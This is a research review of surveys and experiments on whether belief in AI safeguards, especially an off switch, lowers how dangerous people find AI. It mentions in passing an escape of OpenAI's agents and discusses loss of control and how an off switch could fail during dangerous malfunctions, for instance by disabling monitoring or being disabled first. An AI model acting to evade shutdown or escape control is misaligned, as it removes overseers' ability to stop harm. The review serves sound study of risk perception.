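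Participants chose one of six points between "will not happen" and "will happen", which the researchers converted to scores of −100, −60, −20, +20, +60 and +100. For loss of control, experts averaged −24.2, slightly towards "will not happen", and the public averaged +18.1, slightly towards "will happen". These averages are positions on the scale, not probabilities, and they are about one step apart.

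Each person saw only 15 statements, so about 25 experts and 230 members of the public rated this one. If the experts' answers varied about as much here as they did across the whole survey, the margin of error on their average is about 26 points, and the true figure could be anywhere from about −50 to just above zero. The gap between the groups is probably real, because chance would not easily produce one this large, but its size is very uncertain. The experts were also a convenience sample, recruited through academic contacts and mailing lists, and 77 of the 119 were from Germany.

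Experts and the public were much closer on how bad a loss of control would be. On a scale from negative to positive, experts rated it −50.8 and the public −45.8. They disagreed mainly about whether it would happen, as one would expect if experts had more faith in safeguards.

Other answers suggest a different explanation. Experts were also less likely than the public to expect AI more intelligent than humans within ten years (−5.9 for experts, +17.6 for the public) or AI with its own consciousness (−51.7 compared with −10.7). Someone who doubts that such systems will exist by then has little reason to fear losing control of them, with or without safeguards. Experts also don't seem to have assumed that AI would be obedient, since they leaned slightly against the statement that AI will always be subordinate to us in working life, and more so than the public did.

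### What researchers worry about most

The largest of these surveys is from University College London. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers from 4,260 people who had written AI papers. They had emailed 99,516 authors in the summer of 2024, so the final sample is about 4% of those invited. (The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey.)

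The researchers asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, meaning a catastrophe such as human extinction, and 4.0% named keeping AI aligned with human values or under control. Karanam adds in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure for existential risk was about the same in universities and industry. Karanam did most of the sorting and acknowledges that it involved subjective judgment.

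O'Donovan and colleagues take the result as evidence that AI researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology. That may be right, but respondents named only their biggest worry. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could still be more worried about fraud or propaganda, which are happening now. The result therefore doesn't contradict the 2023 survey of AI researchers, many of whom put the chance of such a catastrophe above 10%.

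The result also cannot show that researchers are calm because they trust safeguards. The paper reports no question about whether developers will build safeguards in, and a researcher might leave out existential risk because they think it is far away, impossible, or sure to be prevented. One respondent wrote "Nothing, it's just a software", which sounds like Field's controllable tool outlook.

Overall, researchers were more positive about AI than the public. In the UCL survey, 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, compared with 57% in a 2023 survey of the British public. Two thirds of the researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. Researchers and the public also disagreed about who should be responsible for using AI safely, according to the team's first report on the survey, *Visions,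 values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025).

### What experts recommend

Experts agree much more about what AI companies should do than about what will happen. In 2023, for *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices, and 51 of the experts replied. Every statement was about what "AGI labs" should do. The term covered companies trying to build AGI and others doing similar research, such as Microsoft and Meta.

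Seven practices had the support of 98% of respondents. They included assessing a model's risks before release, testing it for dangerous capabilities, paying outsiders to audit it, and red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses. On average, 85% of respondents supported each of the 50 practices. Staff at the companies were more supportive overall than academics, which is some evidence that the people who would have to carry out the practices didn't object to them in principle.

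Of the 50 statements, the one closest to describing an off switch was that companies should have an emergency response plan and practise using it. The plan might include switching systems off, overriding their outputs or restricting access. This statement ranked 14th in average support.

The 98% and Field's 35% are not directly comparable, so together they don't show that experts want safeguards they don't believe in, though some probably do. The surveys covered different people. Schuett and colleagues chose experts for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, while most of Field's were machine learning researchers, many of whom had barely heard of some basic ideas in safety research. The statements also differed, and someone can want a company to rehearse switching off its systems precisely because they doubt that switching them off would always work.

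The 2023 survey is also weak evidence of what experts expected companies to do. Schuett and colleagues wrote that best practices had not yet emerged and suggested that companies use the results to find measures they hadn't yet adopted. An expert who strongly agreed that companies should test for dangerous capabilities may have expected them to start soon, or never to start unless forced.

Later surveys also show demand for safeguards among experts, though in less detail. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 77% put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. They also cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, who shared the public's wish for more regulation. None of these researchers reports asking experts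 whether they think developers will install adequate safeguards without being forced to.

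## Theories of how belief in safeguards changes perceived risk

How far a belief in safeguards should lower someone's estimate of the danger from AI depends on three probabilities. Call the chance that a system malfunctions dangerously *h*, the chance that its makers have installed a safeguard *q*, and the chance that the safeguard works when needed *w*. The safeguard prevents harm only if it is both present and working, which has a probability of q × w. The residual risk is therefore:

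*residual risk = h × (1 − q × w)*

Suppose a woman puts the chance that AI goes wrong without safeguards (h) at 20%, the chance that its makers install a safeguard (q) at 0.9, and the chance that the safeguard works (w) at 0.9. Then q × w is 0.81, and the residual risk is 20% × 0.19, or 3.8%. Her neighbour agrees about the 20% but puts q and w at 0.5 each. His q × w is only 0.25, so his residual risk is 15%. They disagree only about safeguards, but anyone who saw only their final answers would think they disagreed about how likely AI is to go wrong.

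The formula covers only a single safeguard that prevents either all the harm or none of it, and it leaves out people who misuse a system that is working properly. Its output is also less precise than it looks. Eiser and White warn in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding* that multiplying uncertain probabilities can magnify the errors in them. If h is between 10% and 30%, q between 0.7 and 0.95, and w between 0.5 and 0.95, the residual risk could be anywhere from about 1% to 19.5%.

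### When the danger defeats the safeguard

The most important number to get right is w, the chance that the safeguard works *during a dangerous malfunction*. Suppose a company has recorded 90 harmless malfunctions and 10 dangerous ones, and its off switch worked in 87 of the harmless cases and 3 of the dangerous ones. Someone who uses the switch's overall record will put w at 0.9, but the correct figure for dangerous malfunctions is 0.3. With h at 20% and q at 0.9, the residual risk is 14.6%, nearly four times the 3.8% calculated from the overall record.

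There are ordinary reasons to expect a pattern like this. A frozen program does nothing to keep itself running. A malfunction that can do great harm may be one that has also disabled the monitoring, or one that finishes before anybody notices, and a hacker who takes over a system may disable the off switch first. People who treat the safeguard as independent of the danger are applying its record on everyday faults to the worst ones. Since nearly all of anyone's experience is with everyday faults, they will usually underestimate the risk. (They would overestimate it if operators dealt with serious faults more reliably than trivial ones, which could happen when the serious faults are easy to see.)

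The chance that a safeguard exists can also depend on the danger. Suppose a careful developer has an h of 5% and always installs a safeguard, while a careless one has an h of 35% and installs one 80% of the time. On average h is 20% and q is 0.9, as before, and w is 0.9 for both. But their residual risks are 0.5% and 9.8%, which average about 5.2% rather than 3.8%, because most of the danger comes from the developer less likely to install a safeguard.

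### Perceived control and dread

Few people calculate a risk when they decide how dangerous something is. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perception of risk* (1987) that laypeople respond to the character of a hazard as well as to the number of people it is likely to kill. In the studies he drew on, people rated dozens of hazards on many qualities, which fell into two main groups. Hazards high in "dread" feel uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfair in who they threaten. "Unknown" hazards are new, hard to observe and poorly understood. Dread was the better predictor of how risky laypeople found a hazard and how strictly they wanted it regulated.

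According to this theory, an off switch makes AI seem less dangerous by making it feel controllable. How much the switch reassures people may not match how much it reduces the actual risk. A red button that anyone can picture might calm people more than a filter they never see, even if the filter prevents more harm.

How risky a hazard seems depends a lot on who controls it. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, asked 1,070 people, mostly students in Germany and the Netherlands and online workers in the United States, about 33 hazards, which did not include AI. Participants used seven-point scales to rate how risky each hazard was for their country and how much personal control they had over it. Bicycles scored 4.09 for control, where 4 meant "just the right amount", and 2.23 for risk, while nuclear weapons scored 1.79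 for control and 5.71 for risk.

Other hazards fit this pattern less well. People felt almost as little control over asteroid impacts (2.03) as over nuclear weapons, but rated the risk a middling 3.92. They rated smoking very risky (5.53) despite feeling a fair amount of control over it (3.89). Across all the ratings, perceived risk was only 0.11 standard deviations lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in personal control. A switch in a company's data centre gives the public no personal control, so if personal control is what reassures people, the switch should do little to reassure anyone outside the company.

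AI may also be an unusual hazard. Laypeople have tended to see more danger in nuclear power than experts do, as one would expect from Slovic's account. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, points out that this is not so for AI. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 2% among college graduates. The comparison is weak, however, because the graduates' estimate fell to 1 in 30 million when researchers changed the question format.

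Perceived risk could also fall without any change in beliefs about safeguards. In *AGI imagined*, Zilberman (2026) predicts that the public will see less risk in AI as it becomes a familiar part of institutions and daily life. The article offers no data on this, but the prediction fits Slovic's "unknown" group. If it is right, a fall in worry over several years would be harder to credit to better safeguards.

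### Trust and confidence in place of knowledge

Most people cannot inspect an AI company's safeguards, so they may judge the people responsible for them instead. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, tested this idea with 91 participants and 25 hazards. Participants who trusted the authorities in charge saw much less risk from hazards they knew little about, but trust and perceived risk were not significantly related for hazards they knew well. Siegrist and Cvetkovich concluded that people rely on trust when they lack knowledge.

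Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher (2003), in *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model in the Applied Context*, then divided this reliance on others into two parts. In their model, "trust" comes from believing that the people in charge share one's values, and "confidence" comes from their past performance. Poll questions about confidence in AI companies usually mix the two. In a random sample of 1,313 Swiss citizens, both affected how willing people were to accept electromagnetic fields in their neighbourhood, such as those from a mobile phone mast. Siegrist, Gutscher and Earle (2005), in *Perception of risk*, also treated confidence as a personality trait, a general conviction that everything is under control. Among the 388 people in Switzerland they studied, those with high levels of trust and confidence saw less risk in a range of hazards.

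The best evidence that values and performance matter separately comes from an experiment in *Trust in motives, trust in competence* (Twyman, Harvey and Harries, 2008). In it, 152 students estimated the yearly risk of death from activities such as scuba diving and mining. Each student had two advisers, and one adviser's errors were spread four times as widely as the other's. The students could learn which adviser was more accurate because, in the first half of the experiment, they saw the correct answer after each guess. They also saw a photograph of each adviser and a short text about the adviser's values.

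The students relied more on the more accurate adviser, and they also gave more weight to an adviser who shared their values. On a scale where 0.5 meant relying on both equally, their reliance on the more accurate adviser averaged about 0.6, a modest preference given how much better that adviser was. But the experiment measured whose advice people take, which is only indirect evidence of how dangerous they find the hazard.

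The theory predicts that an AI company can reassure people either with a good safety record or by seeming to share their goals. Since few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies, promises of an off switch should reassure only a minority. Under the theory, people may also judge a failure less harshly when they trust the motives of those responsible. If so, a company should lose more support among its critics than among its admirers after an incident like the escape of OpenAI's agents. However, Twyman and colleagues found no sign of such leniency towards inaccurate advisers.

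A preregistered replication by Pauer and colleagues did not support the claim that trust substitutes for knowledge. They repeated the study from 2000 with its original 25 hazards and eight more. People who trusted the authorities more saw less risk, but the link was slightly stronger for hazards they felt they knew a lot about. A one standard deviation increase in trust went with a decrease in perceived risk of 0.18 standard deviations for those hazards, compared with 0.15 for hazards they felt they knew little about. The original finding may have been a fluke of a small sample, or people may have changed since 2000.

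Pauer and colleagues suggest that trust matters most to people who feel they lack personal control. They had planned this analysis only vaguely, and the difference they found was tiny (0.13 against 0.10). If they are right, people who learn more about AI would still have to rely on trust, because even a machine learning professor has no more power than anyone else to switch off another organisation's model.

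It is also unclear to what extent trust lowers perceived risk. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, concludes that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group of people, and that most of the studies are surveys, which provide little evidence about causes.

### Risk compensation and the levee effect

In the theories so far, people's beliefs about the danger change but the danger itself stays the same. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that safeguards also change behaviour, an effect known as risk compensation. Drivers want to arrive quickly as well as safely, so some will drive faster once seat belts and better-designed cars make crashes less deadly.

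Peltzman's most confident conclusion was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) reports that Peltzman thought the rules saved people inside cars, but that more deaths among people outside them cancelled out the benefit.

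Other researchers have disputed the size of the effect. Robertson notes that several studies found that seat belts and designs meeting federal standards greatly reduced deaths among car occupants. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) examined trends over time and found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefits seemed to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) reran Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no compensation.

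Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) observe that most tests have found some compensation but used national or state totals, which can't show whether the people with safer cars were the ones who drove less carefully. When they studied individual drivers, airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which they took as a sign that drivers had used the extra safety to make faster trips. Some compensation therefore seems likely, but it may not always cancel the benefit.

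With AI, developers and customers would be the ones who compensate. A company that believes its off switch works might release a model sooner, and a customer might let an AI agent handle payments because stopping it looks easy. They would see less risk while h went up. Like pedestrians, some of the people harmed might have had no say in the decision.

Under the formula, if h starts at 20% and q and w really are 0.9, recklessness cannot cancel the benefit, because even with h at 100% the residual risk would be 19%. But people compensate for the protection they *believe* they have, so the danger comes from weak safeguards with a good reputation. If people believe that w is 0.9 when it is really 0.3, h has to rise only from 20% to about 27% to make the risk as high as it would be with no safeguard.

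Flood protection has a similar problem, which geographers call the levee effect. A levee, or river embankment, keeps low-lying land dry in most years, so people build houses there, and the rare flood that gets over or through the levee does far more damage. If a levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, and ten times as much property then goes up behind it, the average yearly loss is unchanged but comes in rarer, larger disasters. When levees around New Orleans failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, about 80% of the city flooded. The levee effect produces this kind of concentrated loss, although we can't tell from the flood alone how many people lived there because of the levees.

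Hospitals, banks and power companies might come to depend on AI systems because they think someone can always shut the systems down, much as people build behind a levee because they think it will protect them. Perceived risk would fall as years passed without a disaster. But as dependence grew, a failure would do more harm and a shutdown would be more disruptive, so operators might hesitate to use the off switch, which would lower w. The formula doesn't account for the growth in harm because it has no term for severity.

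### Safeguards as a sign of danger

A safeguard can also make people more worried by suggesting there is something to worry about. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested this on 246 people at the University of Innsbruck in Austria. Everyone read a short text about "electrosmog", the electromagnetic fields from mobile phones and masts. The text said that an international commission considered existing limits adequate. Three groups also read about a precaution, such as keeping masts away from schools, and a fourth did not.

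The groups that read about a precaution felt more threatened, although the precautions accounted for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 1 time in 100. In a second experiment with 84 people, reading that local authorities wanted residents to have a say in mast placement lowered trust in health protection but had no significant effect on how threatened people felt.

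None of the texts described a protection that the Austrian readers had. One described a recommendation to keep exposure low, another a demand from local communities, and another Switzerland's decision to make its limits ten times stricter in some areas. Austrians who learned that the Swiss had better protection had good reason to feel less safe. The results therefore apply most directly to news that someone is calling for an AI off switch, or that another country requires one. News that a company has installed a working one might have the opposite effect.

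In the formula, the signal raises people's estimate of h, while the safeguard reduces how much of h remains. Suppose someone put h at 5% and assumed there was no safeguard. If they learn of one that they are certain exists and think is 90% reliable, they will be less worried unless their h rises above 50%. If they think it is only 50% reliable, they will be more worried if their h rises above 10%. Someone who had always assumed there was an off switch isn't reassured by hearing about it, so the news only raises their h. If much of the public already takes an off switch for granted, publicity about one could increase worry.

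### Where the predictions differ

Nearly all these theories predict that people who believe in safeguards will see less danger, so a correlation between the two cannot show which theory is right. The comparisons in the table would be more informative.

| Comparison | What the accounts predict |
|---|---|
| A switch that the user holds and an equally reliable one that the company holds | By the formula, both reduce risk equally. If personal control matters, the user's own switch is more reassuring. |
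| Estimates of probability and feelings of dread | The formula applies only to probability. On Slovic's account, dread can fall even if the estimated probability hardly changes. |
| People who know little about AI and people who know a lot | On Siegrist and Cvetkovich's account, trust in developers matters mainly to people who know little. The results of Pauer and colleagues suggest that it matters to both. |
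| A company with a good safety record and one that shares the respondent's values | On the theory of trust and confidence, each is reassuring in its own right. By the formula, shared values should count only if they make a working safeguard more likely. |
| People who had assumed there was a safeguard and people who had assumed there was none | By the formula, news of a safeguard reassures only those who had assumed there was none. If safeguards signal danger, the news alarms those who had assumed there was one. |

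Opinion surveys can't test risk compensation or the levee effect, since both predict the same drop in perceived risk as the formula. Researchers would have to observe what people do, for example whether they give an AI agent their passwords more readily once they know they can stop it.

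## Correlations and experiments on belief in safeguards and perceived risk

Experts who trust that AI can be switched off also tend to think that people overstate its catastrophic risks, as nearly every theory of safeguards and perceived risk predicts. There is much less evidence on whether this trust lowers perceived risk. That evidence comes from the reasons people give for not worrying, differences between people who know more and less about AI, and a few experiments that varied what people read.

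### The reasons people give

In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked a sample of Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and had them explain their answers in their own words. Of the respondents, 31.2% disagreed. The researchers sorted these people's explanations into themes, and one explanation could fall under several.

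| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will be under our control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Few people cited control as their reason for disagreeing. The 0.6% who mentioned AI's lack of a body were two people, so about 340 people must have disagreed in total. The 8.8% who cited control were therefore about 30 people, or a little under 3% of everyone surveyed.

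Most of the 30 don't seem to have had safeguards in mind. Rethink Priorities published ten of their comments, and most of these commenters saw AI as inherently under human control because people program it and it does what they tell it to. Only one mentioned shutting AI down. This person, who admitted to not fully understanding AI, couldn't see why the computer running a dangerous system "cannot just be shut off". Two others were calm only on the condition that AI is regulated, in one case, or handled carefully from the start, in the other.

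The commenter who comes closest to expressing a belief in built-in safeguards argues that companies can obviously control what AI does, because most AI projects have managed to filter out illegal or sexual content. This commenter is reasoning from everyday use, but a filter that blocks obscene replies is weak evidence that anyone could stop a system that was doing serious harm.

The 8.8% may also leave out people who take safeguards so much for granted that they didn't think to mention them. More than a fifth of those who disagreed said that AI was not a threat yet, and many treated this as a sufficient reason. Rethink Priorities points out that it is sufficient only with extra assumptions, such as that people could respond fast enough once AI did become dangerous. Some of these respondents may be counting on emergency measures without saying so.

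The statement itself influenced the answers by comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and many people replied that those are worse. A plain question about how dangerous AI is might have produced more or fewer comments about control.

These answers can't show whether belief in control makes a difference, because Rethink Priorities asked people for their reasons but didn't ask everyone whether AI would stay under human control, so there is no group to compare the 30 people with. Many who agreed with the statement may also believe that AI will stay under control, and still want governments to make sure. People also don't reliably know what caused their opinions. Someone who finds the idea of extinction by AI silly may think of the off switch only when a survey asks them to explain their answer.

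### Why the experts' answers go together

Field asked every expert in the survey about the same statement on turning AIs off, so their answers can be compared. In a sample of this size, two unrelated answers would reach Field's threshold for linking beliefs at most about 1 time in 50, so chance is a poor explanation for the link between trusting that AIs can be turned off and thinking the risks are overstated.

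Trust in the off switch may make experts less worried, or experts who are already unworried may trust the switch more easily. Hope could also explain both, because experts who want AGI soon have a motive to believe that it is safe and that people can stop it.

Another possibility is that a third belief produces both answers. Suppose that half of 100 experts think of AI as software and the other half as an agent. In the software half, 60% trust the off switch and 70% think the risks are overstated. In the agent half, the figures are 10% and 20%. Suppose too that within each half, trusting the switch makes no difference to anyone's view of the risks.

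Of the 35 invented experts who trust the off switch, 22 (63%) think that the risks are overstated, compared with 23 (35%) of the 65 who don't trust it. The two answers correlate at 0.26, just enough for Field to have linked them. The invented experts' answers are also similar to those of the real experts, of whom 35% trusted the off switch and 43% thought that the risks were overstated. Yet convincing an invented expert that the switch is useless would not change their view of the risks.

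One could check for this by comparing only experts who gave the same answer about whether AIs will have goals. If those who trusted the switch were still less worried, a general view of AI as software could not be the whole explanation. But only about 40 of Field's experts agreed that AIs will be tools without goals, and splitting them again would leave groups too small for a reliable comparison.

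People's tendency to agree with survey statements may also have strengthened the link, because experts expressed both trust in the switch and doubts about the risks by agreeing.

### Knowledge of AI and knowledge of AI safety

Field also compared experts by their familiarity with the term "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks too difficult for them to check unaided. Among those familiar with it, 15% believed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of those less familiar.

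This suggests that experts trust the off switch because they haven't encountered the arguments against it, but the sample is small. The two groups average out at 35% only if about 23% of the experts counted as familiar, which is roughly 26 people if all 111 answered. Only about four of them trusted the switch.

The group familiar with the term also probably included most of the safety researchers, none of whom trusted the off switch. If all seven or so knew the term, removing them leaves about four believers among 19 people, or 21%. The gap between the groups then shrinks from 26 points to 20, with a margin of error of about 21, so it might be due to chance. The remaining finding is largely that people who work on AI safety know its vocabulary and doubt the off switch, and those doubts may have led them into the field.

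Knowledge of AI in general seems to relate to concern differently. The most concerned of Field's experts were slightly *less* familiar than the others with standard machine learning concepts. Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes studies and tools on decision-making, surveyed 403 people in the United States in October 2025 and found that self-rated knowledge of AI did not predict concern about it. The two results are compatible, since people rating their own knowledge may be thinking of how well they use a chatbot, how well they can program one, or how much they have read about AI's dangers. If these correlate with concern in different directions, a single rating that combines them could easily show no correlation.

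The audience survey by Kestin and Soares gives a more direct reason to doubt that familiarity with the arguments makes people worry. They asked each person how much they had already heard or read about arguments that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Before the talk, people who had heard a great deal did not rate the danger significantly higher than people who had heard little. That is surprising if the arguments are persuasive and faith in safeguards depends on not knowing them.

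However, everyone in the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject. Those who had heard little about it beforehand may have been unusually worried, since newcomers who assumed that engineers had everything under control would probably not have come. The audience also rated their earlier exposure only after the event, which may have changed some people's view of how much they had known.

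### Telling people that there are no safeguards

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI consciousness, includes an experiment that randomly varied what people knew about safeguards. The study surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public in May 2024. The AI researchers had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 6.2% of those who received the invitation took part. The public sample matched the US population on age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation.

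The experiment asked participants to imagine that it is 2034 and they work at a technology company. In this scenario, they have come to believe, after talking to the company's largest AI model and the engineers who work on it, that the model may have subjective experience, meaning that it can perceive and feel.

Each participant read one of three versions, chosen at random. The control version ended there. The second added that the company had no safeguards or norms to reduce the likelihood of the AI having negative or painful experiences, and the third added that it had them. All participants then answered the question "To what extent would you support or oppose this overall project?" on a scale from strongly oppose (−2) to strongly support (+2), or said they didn't know.

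| Group | Version | Support | Oppose | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Control | 54% | 20% | +0.52 |
| AI researchers | No safeguards | 22% | 56% | −0.60 |
| AI researchers | Safeguards | 56% | 18% | +0.54 |
| Public | Control | 42% | 34% | +0.04 |
| Public | No safeguards | 21% | 60% | −0.70 |
| Public | Safeguards | 48% | 30% | +0.25 |

*Percentages combine "strongly" and "somewhat". The rest were neutral or didn't know. Averages leave out those who didn't know.*

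Learning that there were no safeguards greatly lowered the average score across both samples, by about 0.90 points compared with the control version and about 1.03 points compared with the version that had safeguards. Among AI researchers, a majority in favour of the project became a majority against it. Learning that there *were* safeguards made no significant difference compared with the control version.

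That last result is clearer for researchers than for the public. The researchers' averages in the two versions were nearly identical. In the public sample, the version with safeguards scored 0.21 points higher, with a margin of error of about 0.24. The true effect on the public could therefore be zero or as much as 0.45 points, close to half the distance between having safeguards and having none.

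### What the control group assumed

One interpretation is that people assume there are safeguards unless told otherwise. If so, hearing that a company has them would not change their view, but they would be shocked to hear that it has none.

The averages show roughly how strong the assumption would have to be. Suppose people in the control group weighed both possibilities, so their support fell between that of the other two groups according to how likely they thought safeguards were. The public control group's average of +0.04 is 78% of the way from −0.70 to +0.25, so its members would have put the chance of safeguards at about 78%. Given sampling error, the figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 100%. The same calculation for AI researchers gives 98%.

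These numbers are very high compared with the poll by Bryson Gillette, in which about half of Americans expected expert-level AI to arrive with minimal safeguards. The scenario may explain part of the difference. Even an informal habit among the engineers might count as "safeguards and norms". Participants were also imagining their own employer, and people may think better of a company they work for than of the industry as a whole.

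But the control group may not have assumed anything. The control version never mentions pain, while both other versions do, so some participants may have been happy with the project because it hadn't occurred to them that the AI could suffer. On this account, the version with safeguards alarmed people with the idea of an AI in pain and then reassured them about it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Wiedemann and Schütz's finding that precautions can make people feel more threatened somewhat supports this account.

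People in the control group may already have been thinking about safeguards when they read the scenario. The questionnaire also showed each participant a random seven of 14 statements about AI with subjective experience, three of which concern safeguards that developers might put in place. If the questions came in the order listed in the questionnaire, about nine in ten people in the control group had read at least one of these three statements before the scenario. They would have been thinking about safeguards against "harms and risks" in general, though not necessarily about protecting an AI from pain.

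Bad news may also affect people more than good news. A person with no view about the company's safeguards might be horrified to hear that there are none but only mildly pleased to hear that there are some. Or the version without safeguards may have turned people against the company more than against the project. A firm that suspects its product can suffer and has done nothing about it sounds callous, and people might oppose anything it did.

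Two additions to the experiment would distinguish between most of these explanations. Researchers could ask the control group, after the question about support, whether they thought the company had safeguards. If people assume safeguards exist, most should say yes. Asking beforehand would spoil the test by suggesting the idea to them.

They could add a fourth version, in which participants read that the AI may be able to feel pain but learn nothing about safeguards. If the control group had been assuming safeguards, this version should score about the same as the control. If the control group hadn't thought about pain, it should score lower than both the control version and the one with safeguards. To test whether people were punishing a callous company, they could add another version in which participants read that the engineers want safeguards but nobody has worked out how to build them.

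Even a clear answer would apply to AI catastrophe only by analogy, because the safeguards in this scenario protect the AI from suffering rather than people from the AI. The outcome is also support for a project, which someone can oppose as cruel without thinking it dangerous. One of the 14 statements was that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI systems. But it was about such systems in general, and participants appear to have rated it before they read the scenario, so their ratings can't show whether safeguards made this AI seem less dangerous.

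An experimenter who compared only the control version with the version that had safeguards would have concluded that safeguards don't matter to people, even though their absence mattered a great deal. Researchers who tell people about an AI off switch and find no change in perceived risk could be making the same mistake.

### When people read about the danger first

Seeing AI as dangerous could also cause people to lose faith in safeguards. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this, although its main question was whether describing AI in human terms, as something that "thinks" and "makes decisions", changes what people believe about it.

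Between January and May 2026 the researchers recruited Americans online and gave each person seven or eight pages of articles to read. Some people read about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and others about the recommendation systems that choose what people see on sites like YouTube. Half of each group read a version full of human terms, and half read one without them. A smaller group read articles about the catastrophic risks of AI, called the "Doomsday" packet. After excluding people who did badly on a reading test, the researchers had 815 participants, 97 of them in the Doomsday group.

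Everyone answered questions before and after reading, and two sets of these questions come close to measuring belief in safeguards. One set covered safety testing, such as how far testing an AI system can prevent its use for harmful purposes. The other covered loss of control, including the statement that once AI systems are advanced enough, "humans may no longer be able to turn them off."

Using human terms made no substantial difference to either set when Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies. If people trust the off switch because they think of AI as software, and that view is easy to change, then reading several pages about systems that think and decide should have made them more doubtful about controlling those systems. It didn't, at least not immediately. But a few pages of altered wording is a weak treatment, and it is unlikely to change the mind of someone who has thought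 of computers as tools for 40 years.

The Doomsday packet had stronger effects. Afterwards, people had a more negative view of AI's impact on society and less confidence in safety testing. For the change in confidence, Hou and colleagues found a Bayes factor of about 37, meaning the answers were about 37 times more likely if the packet group's average had changed than if it had stayed the same.

The Doomsday group's drop in confidence in safety testing may not have come from reading about danger, because the questions about safety testing were different before and after, and everyone got the two sets in the same order. If the later questions described problems that are harder to solve by testing, answers would have become more pessimistic whatever people had read. Comparing the Doomsday group with the other four groups, who answered the same questions, would deal with this, but the reported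 test covers only the change within the Doomsday group. The result for AI's impact on society is more trustworthy because that question was the same both times.

The evidence was inconclusive for the questions about loss of control, which are the closest to the off switch. The study had only 97 participants and used different questions before and after, so it could easily have missed a real change. It does show that a person's opinion of AI can fall sharply in under an hour without any clear change in whether they think humans will keep control of it.

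Participants also described a chatbot in slightly more human terms after reading the Doomsday packet, though the evidence for this is weak (a Bayes factor of about 2.7). If the effect is real, reading about catastrophe may make people both more worried and more likely to see AI as an agent. That could produce correlations like Field's even if belief in safeguards isn't the cause.

Kestin and Soares's event at Harvard in March 2026 was a stronger treatment than a packet of articles. Of the 35 people who changed their estimate of the danger, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

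Estimates rose most among newcomers to the arguments. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about them, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, for an average rise of 12 percentage points. The average rise was 10 points among those with moderate exposure and 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. This pattern fits the idea that people start with a comfortable assumption and abandon it when challenged, but it fits equally well with newcomers being easier to persuade of anything or more open to social pressure.

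Kestin and Soares didn't ask about safeguards, so it is impossible to say which assumption the newcomers gave up. Someone whose estimate rose from 50% to 70% might have thought all along that AI without safeguards would have an 80% chance of causing disaster. If she had given safeguards a 37.5% chance of being in place and working, her estimate of the remaining risk would have been 50%. Lowering that chance to 12.5% would raise the estimate to 70%, and the talk would have changed only her confidence in safeguards. But someone who had never believed in safeguards could have given the same two answers just by deciding that AI is more dangerous than she had thought.

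The discussion contained arguments of both kinds. Kestin suggested that language models may be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing, which is a reason to think the underlying danger is smaller. If the survey had included a question about the off switch before and after the discussion, it could have shown whether the people who lost confidence in the switch were the ones whose risk estimates rose.

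### Designing a direct test

Neither Dreksler and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues changed what people knew about an off switch and then measured how dangerous those people found the AI. Researchers who do this should also ask people whether they think the switch would work.

Without the extra question about the off switch, researchers who find no change in perceived risk can't tell whether people believed in the switch and were still worried, or weren't convinced by the text describing it. They should ask about the danger first, so that the question about the switch can't affect the answer about the danger.

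The experiment should also run in the opposite direction. Another group could read about a dangerous new ability in an AI system, with no mention of safeguards, and then rate how likely it is that people could turn the system off. If their trust in the off switch falls, at least part of the correlation between trust and calm must come from perceived danger shaping beliefs about safeguards. Both effects could be real, since a worried person may doubt the off switch and become more worried as a result.

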